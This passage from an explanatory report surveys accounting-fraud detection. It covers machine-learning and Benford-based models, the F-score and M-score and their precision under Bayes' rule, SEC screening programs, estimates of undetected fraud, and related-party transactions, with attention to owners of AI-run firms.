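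Comparing the 2015 draft with the published paper suggests how much this kind of leak can matter. Gow notes that the draft's training data included frauds that continued into the test years. Of the firm-years the draft's model flagged in 2003 to 2005, 18.59% were frauds. For the same years, the published model's figure works out to about 8%, or about 4.5% with Walker's correction. Other details changed between the versions, so the leak may not explain the whole drop.

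Even the corrected test is easier than real use. Bao and colleagues assumed that a fraud becomes known about two years after it happens, but according to *Prediction*, the median time from the last misstated year to the SEC's notice was about 3.7 years. By the end of September 2002, the SEC had issued notices for only 10% of the misstated firm-years from fiscal 2000 that it would eventually pursue, and 30% of those from fiscal 1998. An analyst training a model then would have used data that labeled most of these firm-years as honest. *Prediction* proposes counting a fraud in training only once the SEC has published its notice. This also keeps the same fraud from appearing in both the training and test data, since the notices come out after the last misstated year.

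The choice of test years raises another doubt. Bao and colleagues stopped at 2008 because enforcement fell from around 2009, leaving more frauds undetected. When Walker looked at the results through 2014, each model had found only three more frauds.

### Combinations of variables

Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2020), in *Using machine learning to detect misstatements*, gave their algorithms a wider range of inputs, adding data on share prices, governance and audits to the accounts. Accounting figures did not detect misstatements well by themselves. They became important in combination with audit and market variables. A jump in receivables, for example, might mean little at one company and a lot at another where the auditor has just raised its fee sharply. (The example is invented, but it is the sort of interaction that trees can find and a simple weighted sum can't.)

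Their best-performing approach, also based on boosted trees, caught 29 misstated firm-years in the test sample at least a year before the SEC notices that followed. However, the researchers found very little ability to predict the first year of a misstatement. The model mostly catches frauds already under way, which could still save owners money.

The test by Bertomeu and colleagues has a milder form of the repetition problem. They considered refitting the model on a moving window of years, or excluding companies used to build it, but decided that either choice would leave too little data for tuning. They also ran a check that left out companies with restatements in the training sample. Machine learning still beat logistic regression, but it caught a smaller share of misstatements than in the main test, so some of its success probably came from recognizing repeat offenders.

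The finding about combinations is bad news for the owner of a small AI-run firm, which may have no share price and no outside auditor. The firm's accounts would then be the only one of these inputs available.

### Forecasting a misstatement before it starts

*Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) describes a model meant to give a warning before any misstatement exists. It relies on Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers:

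expected share of first digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1 ÷ d)

About 30.1% of figures should start with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. Adjustments disturb this pattern. For example, a manager who raises a $9.6 million figure to $10.2 million changes its first digit from 9 to 1. The researchers measure the disturbance by comparing the actual share of each first digit in a company's quarterly accounts with the expected share. They then average the nine gaps and correct for the number of figures available.

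Legitimate adjustments disturb the digits too, so a large gap in a single quarter means little. A change of accounting policy might widen the gap once, after which it should settle. The model flags a gap that keeps growing, on the theory that managers usually bend the rules a little further each quarter before they break them. At HP Inc., which the paper describes as overstating revenue and inventory in 2015 and 2016, the warning first appeared in late 2010 and never went away. It may have given four years' notice, or it may have been a false alarm that looked correct only because of a later, unrelated misstatement.

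In a hold-out sample, the model flagged 90.58% of misreporting companies one year ahead and 74.14% three or more years ahead. It also wrongly flagged about 30% of the other companies. Much of the difference between its precision of 36.29% and Bao and colleagues' 4.5% comes from the base rate of misreporting. The published figures imply that about 16% of the hold-out sample were misreporters, partly because the study counts restatements and class-action lawsuits as well as SEC notices. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate but a base rate of 1%, precision would be about 3%.

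Comparisons between studies often run into this difficulty. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* compares nine machine learning models with logistic regression on Chinese companies. It counts 6,790 of 48,746 firm-years as fraud, or 14%, which is about twenty times the rate in Bao and colleagues' data.

The Benford researchers call their measure "human intervention", but an AI agent that adjusts a reserve also changes the digits. Invented figures may be different, since a language model could produce numbers with their own distribution of digits, and an owner would have to test for that.

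In *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning*, Parker, Jiang and colleagues also try to forecast misstatements one and two years ahead, using raw accounts, audit variables and qualitative features. Their model updates continuously as new information arrives, which is closer to how an auditor or regulator would use it than fitting it once to old data. It beat their benchmarks at both horizons on data it had not been trained on. Frost (2026) reports that Parker is now exploring machine learning for real-time fraud detection.

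### Reading the text

Ratios can miss a fraud that leaves the main figures consistent, so some researchers also look at what companies write. Lee describes a model that Richard Crowley, an accounting professor, helped build. It scores companies by the topics their filings discuss. Zale's, an American jeweler, improperly recorded television advertising costs as assets from 2004 to 2009. WorldCom had also recorded costs as assets, and the M-score missed it. The filings model scored Zale's at or above the 97th percentile every year from the second year of the misreporting onward.

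A known fraud chosen in hindsight is a poor test of the model, though it illustrates it well, because nobody would write about a company the model had missed. Beneish puts the model's false-positive rate at 49%, but its percentile ranking may still be useful to someone who investigates only the top few percent.

Large language models should be better at working out what a filing means, but they are much harder to test fairly. A model trained on internet text up to 2025 has almost certainly processed articles about Wirecard's collapse, so it may "detect" the fraud in Wirecard's 2017 report by recalling the scandal. Removing the company's name may not help if the business description or the figures still identify the company. This is the Delphi problem on a larger scale, and relabeling 17 cases would not fix it.

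A clean test would use only accounts published after the model's training data ended, and researchers would then have to wait for the frauds to be discovered. If the SEC's notices still take around 3.7 years, half of the relevant cases from fiscal 2025 would remain unknown until about 2029. A study from 2025 or 2026 that uses these labels can therefore show accuracy only on old frauds, and high accuracy on those is weak evidence that a language model would catch new ones.

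### The SEC's own screens

A regulator can use a less accurate screen than most other users can, because it decides how many flagged companies to investigate. Beneish reports that several fraud models are worth their cost for regulators, but none are for auditors. A regulator can also act on a correct prediction at any time, whereas an investor betting against the shares can lose money if the fraud takes too long to surface.

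In December 2012, Craig Lewis, then the SEC's chief economist, described the Accounting Quality Model. It built on the discretionary accruals of the Jones model and added two kinds of evidence. "Risk indicators" were features directly associated with earnings management, such as accounting policies that raise profit. "Risk inducers" were pressures to manage earnings, such as losing customers to competitors. Because American companies tag the figures in their filings in a machine-readable format, the SEC could compute a score soon after a filing arrived.

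The press nicknamed the tool RoboCop, which oversold it. SEC staff presented it as a way to decide where people should look. Discretionary accruals are a noisy measure, and the SEC has not published the model's sensitivity or precision. By the mid-2010s, officials were describing a successor, the Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment program, which showed staff many measures of a company's reporting side by side instead of relying mainly on one score.

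Automated screening may also deter some misstatements. Cao, Liang and Moon found fewer of them when machines read companies' filings (*Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*).

### Earnings that round up too often

The SEC's EPS Initiative looks for a much narrower sign, small accounting changes that push a company's reported earnings per share (EPS) up by a cent. EPS is profit divided by the number of shares, and American companies report it to the nearest cent. Cedar Tools, an invented company, has 100 million shares and earns $24.4 million in a quarter, or 24.4 cents a share, so it reports $0.24. If analysts expected $0.25, the shares may fall. But if the finance chief lowers the estimate of unpaid bills by $100,000, profit rises 0.4% to 24.5 cents a share, and Cedar reports $0.25, which meets the analysts' forecast.

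Anyone can look for strategic rounding by recalculating earnings per share to a tenth of a cent and noting the last digit. Over many companies and quarters, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about 10% of the time. A 4 just misses rounding up, so managers have the most reason to avoid it and can change it most easily. Researchers who found too few 4s in American accounts named the pattern "quadrophobia". According to *Prevention is Better than Cure*, a 2022 study by Malenko, Grundfest and Shen found strategic rounding as early as five years before a misstatement.

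The test is weak for a single company. Over ten years, or 40 quarters, Cedar should report about four 4s. The chance that an honest company reports none is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so among 5,000 honest companies about 74 would have no 4s by luck. Over five years the chance rises to 12%. The test also needs precise accounts. If Cedar rounded its profit to the nearest million dollars, outsiders could not work out the tenth of a cent.

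The SEC has not published its exact method and says only that the initiative uses data analytics to find potential violations. It announced the first two cases in September 2020, and at least three more followed.

| Company | Announced | Penalty | What the SEC said the company did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interface (carpet tiles) | September 2020 | $5 million | Made manual accounting adjustments without support |
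| Fulton Financial (banking) | September 2020 | $1.5 million | Reversed an allowance on mortgage-servicing rights in a later quarter than it should have |
| Healthcare Services Group (cleaning and catering) | August 2021 | $6 million | Recorded the cost of settling lawsuits too late |
| Rollins (pest control) | April 2022 | $8 million | Cut reserves without support |
| Gentex (car mirrors) | February 2023 | $4 million | Reduced its accrual for staff bonuses without proper support |

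All five companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. The amounts were small, often about a cent per share. Each company had adjusted an item that depends on judgment or timing, so an outsider would have trouble showing that any single figure was wrong. The digits could help the SEC decide where to look, but to establish a violation it still needed the companies' internal records, which showed who had changed the figure and what support they had for it.

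Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these screens the SEC runs in 2026. The Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment program appears to be the last general screen of company accounts that SEC officials have described in any detail. No well-known EPS Initiative case has followed Gentex, which might mean the SEC has lost interest, companies have become more careful, or investigations are still under way.

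## How often the scores are right

Enron's F-score of 2.76 for 2000 put its risk of misstatement at nearly three times the average. An owner who sees such a score will want to know how many companies that score this high are misstating. The published counts of correct and false flags are enough to work this out for the F-score, but the answer for the M-score depends heavily on which test of it the owner trusts.

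### The F-score's flags

Dechow and colleagues call a score above 1 "above normal risk" and a score above 2.45 "high risk". They also report how many firm-years fall into the riskiest fifth, which begins at a score of about 1.4. The table gives the results for Model 1, with precision worked out from their counts. The top row shows the results of flagging every firm-year, whatever its score.

| Cut-off | Misstating firm-years flagged (of 494) | Other firm-years flagged (of 132,967) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision | False flags per correct one |
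| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 494 | 132,967 | 100% | 100% | 0.37% | 269 |
| 1.00 | 339 | 48,282 | 68.6% | 36.3% | 0.70% | 142 |
| 1.40 | 252 | 26,440 | 51.0% | 19.9% | 0.94% | 105 |
| 2.45 | 93 | 6,665 | 18.8% | 5.0% | 1.38% | 72 |

At a cut-off of 1, the score catches about two-thirds of the known misstatements, but more than 99 of every 100 flags are false. Raising the cut-off to 2.45 makes the flags slightly more reliable, with one in 73 correct, but the score then misses four out of five misstating firm-years. Enron scores above this cut-off, but so do 6,665 firm-years with no known misstatement.

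The score classifies 63.7% of all firm-years correctly at a cut-off of 1, but a rule that never flagged anyone would manage 99.6%.

These counts come from the same data that Dechow and colleagues used to fit the model, which usually makes results look better than they would on new data. They therefore refitted a version of Model 3 on the years up to 1998 and tested it on 1999 to 2002. It correctly flagged 79 of 107 misstating firm-years and wrongly flagged 6,778 of the 17,676 others. Precision was 1.15%, higher than in the fitting data.

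### Why a rare event has this effect

At a base rate of 0.37%, fewer than four in 1,000 firm-years are misstated, while the F-score at a cut-off of 1 wrongly flags about 362. Even if it caught every misstatement, only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. The share of all firm-years that are both misstated and flagged is sensitivity × base rate. The share that are flagged but not misstated is false-positive rate × (1 − base rate). Precision is the first share divided by the total of the two:

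precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

For the F-score at a cut-off of 1:

precision = (0.686 × 0.0037) ÷ (0.686 × 0.0037 + 0.363 × 0.9963) = 0.0025 ÷ 0.3643 = 0.7%

Written as odds, the same rule separates the quality of the test from the rarity of the event:

odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate)

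Before any test, the odds that a firm-year is misstated are 1 to 269. The F-score's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate is 0.686 ÷ 0.363 = 1.89, so a flag raises the odds to 1 to 142. For a flag to be right half the time, this ratio would have to be 269, which at the present sensitivity would require a false-positive rate of about 0.25% instead of 36.3%.

The odds formula also explains why the score seemed to improve on later data. In the 1999 to 2002 test, the ratio was 1.93, almost the same as before. Precision rose because misstatement was more common in those years, at 0.60% of firm-years.

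High sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that most flags are correct. CoBS Insights' *Predicting fraud before it happens* (2026) describes a model that has identified around 88% of the American listed companies that went on to commit fraud since 2006, often up to four years ahead. That result is impressive only if the model flagged few other companies, since a rule that flagged every company would identify 100%. At a base rate of 0.37%, a test with 88% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of about 0.33% for half its flags to be correct.

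### The M-score in later tests

The M-score's first results were much better. On a hold-out sample (companies Beneish had not used to fit the model), it missed 50% of the manipulators and wrongly flagged 7.2% of the innocent companies, according to CFA Institute. Its ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate was therefore about 6.9, more than three times the F-score's. At a base rate of 0.37%, precision would be about 2.5%, or 39 false flags for each correct one.

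Later tests gave a wide range of results. *Predicting financial statement manipulation in South Africa* (2023) collects several of them and adds its own. (Readers who consult these papers should check what each means by "type I" and "type II" errors. A false positive is a type I error for Dechow and colleagues but a type II error in the South African paper.)

The scores look most accurate in tests on matched samples, in which researchers pair each known manipulator with one similar company. A Malaysian study by Aghghaleh and colleagues compared 82 fraudulent observations with 82 others. The M-score flagged 57 of the frauds and 19 of the others, and the study reported 75% precision. That figure depends on the researchers' choice to make half the sample fraudulent. At a base rate of 0.37%, the same error rates would give a precision of 1.1%.

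The largest test, in Beneish and Vorst's *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (2021), covers 768 manipulated American firm-years and 136,144 others from 1979 to 2016. The South African paper reports that the M-score caught 23.18% of the manipulated firm-years with a precision of 0.76%, while the F-score caught 64.71% with a precision of 0.92%. These figures imply false-positive rates of about 17% and 39%.

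The next table puts the tests on a common footing by applying the same base rate, 0.37%, to all of them.

| Test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Ratio | Precision at a 0.37% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-score, original hold-out sample | 50.0% | 7.2% | 6.9 | 2.5% |
| M-score, Malaysia | 69.5% | 23.2% | 3.0 | 1.1% |
| M-score, US, 1979–2016 | 23.2% | 17.1% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| F-score, original data, cut-off 1 | 68.6% | 36.3% | 1.9 | 0.7% |
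| F-score, Malaysia | 73.2% | 20.7% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| F-score, US, 1979–2016 | 64.7% | 39.3% | 1.6 | 0.6% |

A ratio of 1 would mean the test does no better than chance, and the M-score's ratio on the largest sample was not far above 1. A flag in that sample raised the estimated risk only from the base rate of 0.56% to 0.76%.

It isn't clear why the M-score did so much worse than in 1999. The original sample was small and may have contained unusually blatant cases. Accounting rules and methods of fraud have also changed. The M-score may also be better at finding famous frauds than the ordinary cases on the SEC's list. The South African paper cites a 2013 study, co-written by Beneish, in which the M-score identified 71% of manipulators in American data from 1993 to 2010, and those cases were among the most prominent accounting scandals of the period.

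Results outside the United States are mostly poor. Lu and Zhao found that the M-score detected 29.63% of the frauds in a sample of Chinese listed companies. The South African paper tested both scores on companies listed in Johannesburg from 2006 to 2018. It used enforcement actions, forced restatements and qualified audit opinions to classify 23 firm-years as manipulated and 2,320 as not manipulated. The best version of the M-score detected 6 of the 23, and the F-score detected 12.

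With only 23 firm-years to detect, one more detection would raise the sensitivity by more than four percentage points. The firm-years come from only nine companies, and 16 of the firm-years are in consumer goods, the sector of the two large frauds at Steinhoff and Tongaat-Hulett. The test is therefore weak evidence about South African fraud in general.

Refitting the formulas to South African data did not solve the problem. The refitted M-score was more precise but caught fewer manipulators. The refitted F-score caught many more, but its false positives rose almost as much. Only one of the M-score's eight ratios and one of the F-score's seven inputs differed significantly between manipulated and other firm-years, so changing the weights could do little to separate the two groups.

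Some researchers use the scores to estimate how common fraud is, but false flags can make these estimates far too high. If a test flags 40% of honest companies, someone who counts flags will estimate a 40% fraud rate in a country with no fraud. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* flags one-third of its companies, an unknown share of them wrongly.

### Who can afford false flags

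A test with low precision can still be worth using. If a check costs $1 and a missed fraud costs $1 million, an investigator should accept a great many false alarms.

Dechow and colleagues work through a version of this trade-off in which each investigation costs $1 and always reveals any misstatement. Investigating every firm-year that scores above a cut-off of 1 costs $48,621 and finds 339 misstatements, or $143 for each. They conclude that an auditor should use this cut-off if a missed misstatement costs at least $143, and investigate every firm-year if it costs more than $250.

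The second part of this advice is based on an average cost, but the cost of finding each additional misstatement matters more. Going from a cut-off of 1 to investigating everyone adds 84,840 investigations and finds 155 more misstatements, at about $547 per additional misstatement. An auditor who loses $300 from each missed misstatement would do better to stop at a cut-off of 1.

Beneish and Vorst replaced these hypothetical dollars with estimates of real costs. Of the seven fraud models they compared, even the best produced more than 100 false positives for every true positive. Newer models caught more frauds than the M-score but also flagged many more innocent companies. The results were similar when the researchers used restatements instead of fraud cases. Whether a model was worth using depended on the user.

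**Auditors.** None of the seven models was worth its cost to auditors, even among companies where misreporting was more likely than usual. Beneish illustrates this with a model that catches 70% of frauds and flags 40% of other firm-years. In the 1979 to 2016 data, this means about 217 frauds caught and 54,400 false positives. Catching a fraud saves the auditor an average of $156 million, and a false positive costs an average of $1.2 million:

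benefit = 217 × $156 million = $33.9 billion

cost = 54,400 × $1.2 million = $65.3 billion

The calculation counts each fraudulent company once but counts innocent companies again every year. Counting both by firm-year would give the same model about 101 false positives for each true one instead of 251. Beneish's way of counting seems reasonable for an auditor, who can avoid the cost of a fraud only once but pays for every false alarm. But the result depends on a few very large cases. The median saving from catching a fraud is only $6.5 million, so screening looks even less attractive for a typical fraud.

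Auditors also worry about lawsuits. Beneish consulted for Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and discussed the models with lawyers at Andersen and two other large accounting firms. He found that the firms were unwilling to use them unless they produced fewer false positives. He then tried to improve the M-score for auditors but could not catch more frauds without flagging more innocent companies.

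For investors, only the M-score, and the F-score at higher cut-offs, provided a net benefit across all companies. They did so even though about 130 false flags would cost far more than one correct flag saves, under the losses Beneish assumed when he set the M-score's cut-off (40% for a missed manipulator and 2% for a false flag). A likely explanation is that many of the falsely flagged companies are poor investments anyway. The 2013 study found that shares of companies with high M-scores returned about 10.9 percentage points a year less than those of companies with low M-scores, so an investor who avoids a high-scoring company may gain even if its accounts are honest.

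Several models were worth using for regulators, partly because regulators choose how many flagged companies to investigate and because an innocent company loses relatively little if it is investigated. Beneish and Vorst estimate that loss from cases in which the SEC refused a Freedom of Information Act request. A refusal can reveal that an investigation is under way, but the resulting fall in the company's market value was fairly small.

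Beneish created the M-score, so he has an interest in these results, which favor it. In a letter to a journal's editors, he defended it by saying it classifies about 83% of companies correctly, against 64% for the F-score. On that same measure, a rule that flags nobody scores over 99%. However, the finding that auditors should not use any of the models, including his, goes against his interest. Kelley School of Business also quotes him as saying that the M-score detected Enron for Andersen before the collapse, but this claim would be more useful with a count of the other Andersen clients it flagged.

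### Frauds that nobody caught

All these calculations treat a flagged company as innocent unless someone caught it, so some of the "false" flags may be correct, a possibility Dechow and colleagues raise. The average F-score of their misstating companies was already about 1.5 before the misstatement, rose to about 1.9 during it and fell to about 1.0 afterwards. They suggest that managers use up the freedom accounting rules allow before they misstate their accounts, and that many of the flagged companies may also be using up that freedom.

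The South African evidence fits this explanation. Companies counted as wrongly flagged had discretionary accruals at least as high as those of the known manipulators. Their accounting may have been aggressive but legal, or they may have been manipulators that South African regulators missed, and the scores can't distinguish between the two.

A flag raised two years before a fraud also counts as false in these tables, though an owner might find it useful. But Dechow and colleagues identified 676 misstating companies, so even if the F-score had flagged every one in each of the three years before its misstatement, those early flags would explain only 2,028 of the 48,282 false positives.

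Undetected fraud could matter much more, but its extent is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of cases. The fall of Arthur Andersen provided a natural experiment, an event that happens to sort companies into groups much as a researcher would have. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke, all its clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched for other frauds like Enron's.

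Three finance researchers compared the frauds that came to light at former Andersen clients with those at other companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that people uncovered fraud at 6% of the former Andersen clients and at 2% of the others. If both groups had committed the same amount of fraud, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the Andersen clients, then 6% is the true rate. Ordinary scrutiny exposed only 2%, or one-third of it. In general:

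share of fraud normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

The sample contained 353 Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. The researchers counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001, when nobody could have anticipated the extra scrutiny, and that came to light by the end of 2003. They used four measures of misconduct:

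| Measure | Share normally detected |
| --- | --- |
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 29% |
| Restatements, other than clerical errors | 34% |
| Securities fraud in general | 47% |
| AAERs | 52% |

Their best estimate, 33%, combines the first two rows because new auditors are most likely to find those kinds of problems. Its 95% confidence interval is 24% to 45%.

The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. Andersen's conviction isn't evidence that they were, because it was for obstructing justice, not for bad auditing, and the Supreme Court later overturned it unanimously. On eight measures from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. But some of those measures were the M-score and F-score themselves, and others counted only frauds that someone had caught, which weakens this evidence. Better evidence is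 that the difference between the two groups disappeared from 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. If Andersen's clients had been more dishonest, some of the difference would probably have persisted.

The other assumption, that scrutiny exposed all fraud at former Andersen clients, is surely false. Any fraud that stayed hidden there would mean that ordinary scrutiny catches even less than the estimated third. Extra scrutiny of other companies after Enron would also make that estimate too high.

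Counting restatements may make the hidden share of fraud look too large, because some of the additional restatements may reflect a new auditor's stricter judgment rather than hidden fraud. An auditor that takes over a disgraced firm's client has good reason to insist on correcting doubtful figures, and can blame its predecessor for them.

The researchers then divided the misconduct that had come to light by 33% to estimate the total. The figures are averages for large American companies from 1998 to 2005.

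| Measure | Known share of companies in a year | Estimated total | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securities fraud | 3.4% | 10% | 7–14% |
| AAERs | 2.6% | 8% | 6–11% |
| Restatements, other than clerical errors | 13.5% | 41% | 30–55% |

The researchers' main estimate of 10% is based on shareholder lawsuits that companies settled for at least $3 million, so no court established intent. It also includes cases in which the accounts were correct. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that part of its revenue came from price-fixing, which no accounting ratio would reveal. The estimate uses a detection share of 33%, which comes from auditor-detected fraud and restatements. Using securities fraud's own detection share of 47% would lower the estimate to about 7%.

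### Precision with a higher base rate

The scores look much better when Bayes' rule uses a base rate of 10% instead of the F-score's 0.37%, but the calculation is only illustrative because the two rates measure different things. The 0.37% rate covers companies of all sizes from 1979 to 2002 and counts only earnings overstatements that the SEC pursued. The 10% rate covers large companies around the dot-com boom and counts many other kinds of misconduct.

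The two base rates differ by a factor of 27, and undetected fraud accounts for only a factor of 3. The rest comes from differences in definition, company size and period. Tripling the 0.37% to include undetected fraud gives about 1.1%, a closer comparison that the table also includes.

| Test | Precision at 0.37% | Precision at 1.1% | Precision at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-score, cut-off 1 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 17% |
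| F-score, cut-off 2.45 | 1.4% | 4.0% | 29% |
| M-score, original hold-out sample | 2.5% | 7.2% | 44% |
| M-score, US, 1979–2016 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 13% |

Even at the 10% base rate in the last column, the F-score's precision of 17% is less than twice the 10% an owner would get by picking companies at random. A higher base rate makes a flag more likely to be right without making the test any more informative.

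The table is also based on the assumption that the scores flag hidden frauds as often as known ones. Nobody has tested this, and hidden frauds may have stayed hidden partly because their accounts looked normal. The F-score at a cut-off of 1 flags about 36.4% of all firm-years. If 10% of firm-years were fraudulent and the score flagged hidden frauds as often as known ones, about 19% of its flags would be correct. This is slightly above the table's 17% because some of the apparent false positives would be real frauds. If the score flagged hidden frauds only as often as honest companies, about 10% of its flags would be correct, which is almost no better than chance.

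Nobody knows the base rate or the error rates for AI-run firms, though an owner could put a guess into the odds formula. The owner should also be careful about how often to run the test, because each run is another chance of a false flag. Listed companies publish full accounts once a year, while software agents could close the books every month or every day. If an honest firm had a 5% chance of a false flag each month, and the months were independent, it would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

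## Transactions with related parties and hidden counterparties

The M-score and the F-score use only amounts, so they treat a sale to a hospital the same as a sale to the manager's brother, though the difference can matter a great deal to the owners. A related party is a person or entity that controls the firm, is controlled by it, or has close ties to it or its managers. The law chapter *Related Party Transactions* (2024) explains that such a party may get better terms through its influence than it could at arm's length, as a stranger to the firm.

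Insiders can use a friendly counterparty to take money out of a company or to make its business look larger than it is. In both cases, the company's accruals may look normal.

### Three uses of a friendly counterparty

In an honest year, Alder Pumps has sales of $900,000, costs of $800,000, and earnings and cash from operations of $100,000. Suppose the manager's sister owns a foundry, and Alder buys 1,000 castings from it at $160 each when any other foundry would charge $100. The sister gains $60,000 at the expense of Alder's owners. Lawyers call this tunneling. The books are accurate, since Alder did pay $160 a casting. Earnings and cash from operations both fall to $40,000.

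Fisman and Wang's *Trading Favors within Chinese Business Groups* describes how a controlling shareholder can do the same thing by buying the company's assets cheaply. Someone who owns 30% of a company and moves $100 from it to a business of their own gains $100 there and loses $30 as a shareholder, for a net gain of $70 at the other shareholders' expense.

In a round trip, a company sends money out and books its return as revenue. Alder lends $200,000 to a consultancy that belongs to a friend of the manager. The consultancy passes the money to a distributor, who uses it to pay for $200,000 of pumps that never leave Alder's warehouse. Alder has a paid sale and a loan that nobody will repay. Its cash flow statement lists the loan under investing and the distributor's payment under operations, so earnings and cash from operations both rise to $300,000. If Alder had instead paid the consultancy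 for "advice", the expense would have canceled the profit on the false sale, and only revenue would have grown. That may still be enough for a manager whose investors care about growth.

The third method is to invent the customer. Invoices to a fake customer would pile up unpaid, so the manager invents the payments too and claims that a trustee, someone who holds money on another's behalf, is keeping the money in an account abroad. Alder can't spend cash that doesn't exist, so the false balance keeps growing. After five years of fake sales at $200,000 a year, it would be $1 million, and Alder might still have to borrow to pay wages.

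The table compares the methods, in thousands of dollars.

| Alder's year | Sales | Earnings | Cash from operations | Accruals | What is false in the books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Nothing |
| Overpriced castings | 900 | 40 | 40 | 0 | Nothing, if Alder discloses the sister |
| Round trip through "advice" | 1,100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | A sale and a cost |
| Round trip through a loan | 1,100 | 300 | 300 | 0 | A sale and a loan |
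| Invented customer and cash | 1,100 | 300 | 300 | 0 | A sale and a bank balance |

Asking the bank for Alder's balance would expose only the last of these. After a round trip the money is really in the account, so an owner would have to trace who received the loan and where they sent it. A weaker clue is that Alder's extra $200,000 of operating cash immediately went out again as lending. Companies that report healthy profits but keep spending the proceeds on loans and acquisitions may be round-tripping money, or they may just be expanding.

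### Disclosure and the auditor's questions

International accounting rules require a company to describe its related-party relationships, the amounts involved and any outstanding balances. American companies must also report dealings above a certain size with directors, officers and large shareholders. This threshold rose from $60,000 to $120,000 in 2006, according to *Discussion of “Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?”* (Jorgensen and Morley, 2017). Some countries go beyond disclosure. Canada requires a vote of the minority shareholders and an independent valuation for certain deals, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange prohibits loans to directors.

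Readers may not understand a deal even when a company discloses it. Enron's notes mentioned partnerships that its finance chief ran, but few readers could work out what they did. In *The SEC and the Courts’ Cooperative Policing of Related Party Transactions*, Min examined the disclosures of fifty of the largest American companies and came to doubt that the current rules work well, partly because they are ambiguous.

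The PCAOB's *AS 2410* requires auditors to ask management for the names of the company's related parties, the nature of each relationship, and the terms and purpose of each transaction. Auditors must also ask why the company dealt with a related party instead of an unrelated one.

All of these questions go to management. If the sister's foundry is registered in a lawyer's name and the manager leaves it off the list, the auditor sees an ordinary supplier. The auditor is supposed to test whether the list is complete, but Alder may have 400 suppliers, and some countries' company registers don't show the real owners. Comparing prices might expose an inflated price for castings, but it would do little to expose an inflated consultancy fee, because advice has no standard price.

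The PCAOB adopted this standard in 2014, under the name AS 18, and the change seems to have had some effect. *Economic Consequences of Auditing Standards* compared affected companies with others of similar size, profitability and industry over six years. Related-party dealings fell after the change, mainly those outside the company's ordinary business, such as loans and consulting fees. Audit fees rose, especially at small companies with smaller auditors. Fewer disclosed dealings could mean that managers stopped making them or that they hid them better. Hope, Lu and Peng (2025), in *Economic Consequences of AS 18*, found that the risk of restatement fell as well, which makes the first explanation more likely. (A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published.)

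*Deficiencies in Auditing Related-Party Transactions* examined 43 cases in which the SEC took action against auditors over related-party work, and attributed most of the failures to auditors not being skeptical or careful enough. Stricter standards probably would not have prevented those failures. But the study covers only audits that went badly wrong, so it can't show how many managers gave up a questionable deal because they expected an auditor to ask about it.

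An AI-run firm could have the same problem if the agents that sign up suppliers also keep the list of suppliers. An owner checking for ties between them would have to start with that list.

### Whether disclosed dealings predict trouble

Related-party dealings are too common for most to be abusive. A family company may rent its office from the founder, and a business group may buy parts from its own subsidiary because it trusts the quality. Singh and Kumar (2024) report that the number of related parties in transactions disclosed by companies listed in Bombay rose from 1,064 in 2011–12 to 63,025 in 2021–22. Much of that increase probably reflects fuller reporting, since actual dealings are unlikely to have grown sixtyfold in ten years. Singh and Kumar still treat their estimates as lower bounds because some alleged cases went unreported.

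Kohlbeck and Mayhew (2017), in *Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?*, collected the disclosures of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, for 2001, 2004 and 2007. Companies with related-party dealings were more likely to restate their accounts later. The association came from "tone" transactions, their term for dealings such as loans to insiders, consulting fees and donations to an insider's charity. Ordinary business dealings, such as purchases and leases, did not have the same association. They think managers who accept such favors also tend to be lax about the accounts, so the dealings are a sign of that laxity rather than the cause of the errors.

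Companies with simple dealings of this kind also paid lower audit fees, which is odd because an auditor should do more work for a riskier client. Kohlbeck and Mayhew suggest that the managers wanted less monitoring and bargained for a cheaper audit. Jorgensen and Morley offer another explanation, which would weaken the red flag. If auditors look harder at companies with insider dealings, they will find more errors there even if those companies make no more errors than others. Researchers can't decide between the two explanations without knowing who discovered each misstatement, which the databases don't record. The change in the disclosure threshold adds noise, since a $100,000 consulting contract would count in the 2004 data but might not appear in the 2007 data.

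As with the scores, a real correlation can still be a poor warning sign when the event it predicts is uncommon. Many of the flags that correctly predict a restatement would also point to honest mistakes, because most restatements don't involve fraud.

The order of events may be more informative than the size of the dealings. In *Not All Related Party Transactions (RPTs) Are the Same*, Ryngaert and Thomas (2012) found that the total volume of disclosed dealings generally had no significant association with profitability or market value. They then separated dealings that began before the counterparty became a related party from those that began afterwards. Suppose Alder has bought castings from a foundry for ten years, and the foundry's owner then joins Alder's board. The two agreed their terms as strangers, and dealings like these were harmless at worst. But if a director joins the board first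 and then opens a foundry to supply Alder, the two never bargained at arm's length. Companies with this second kind of dealing were less profitable, and their shares fell significantly when they first disclosed it. They were also more likely to get into financial distress or withdraw their shares from registration. An owner can tell the two kinds apart by comparing two dates, which is much less work than judging whether a price is fair.

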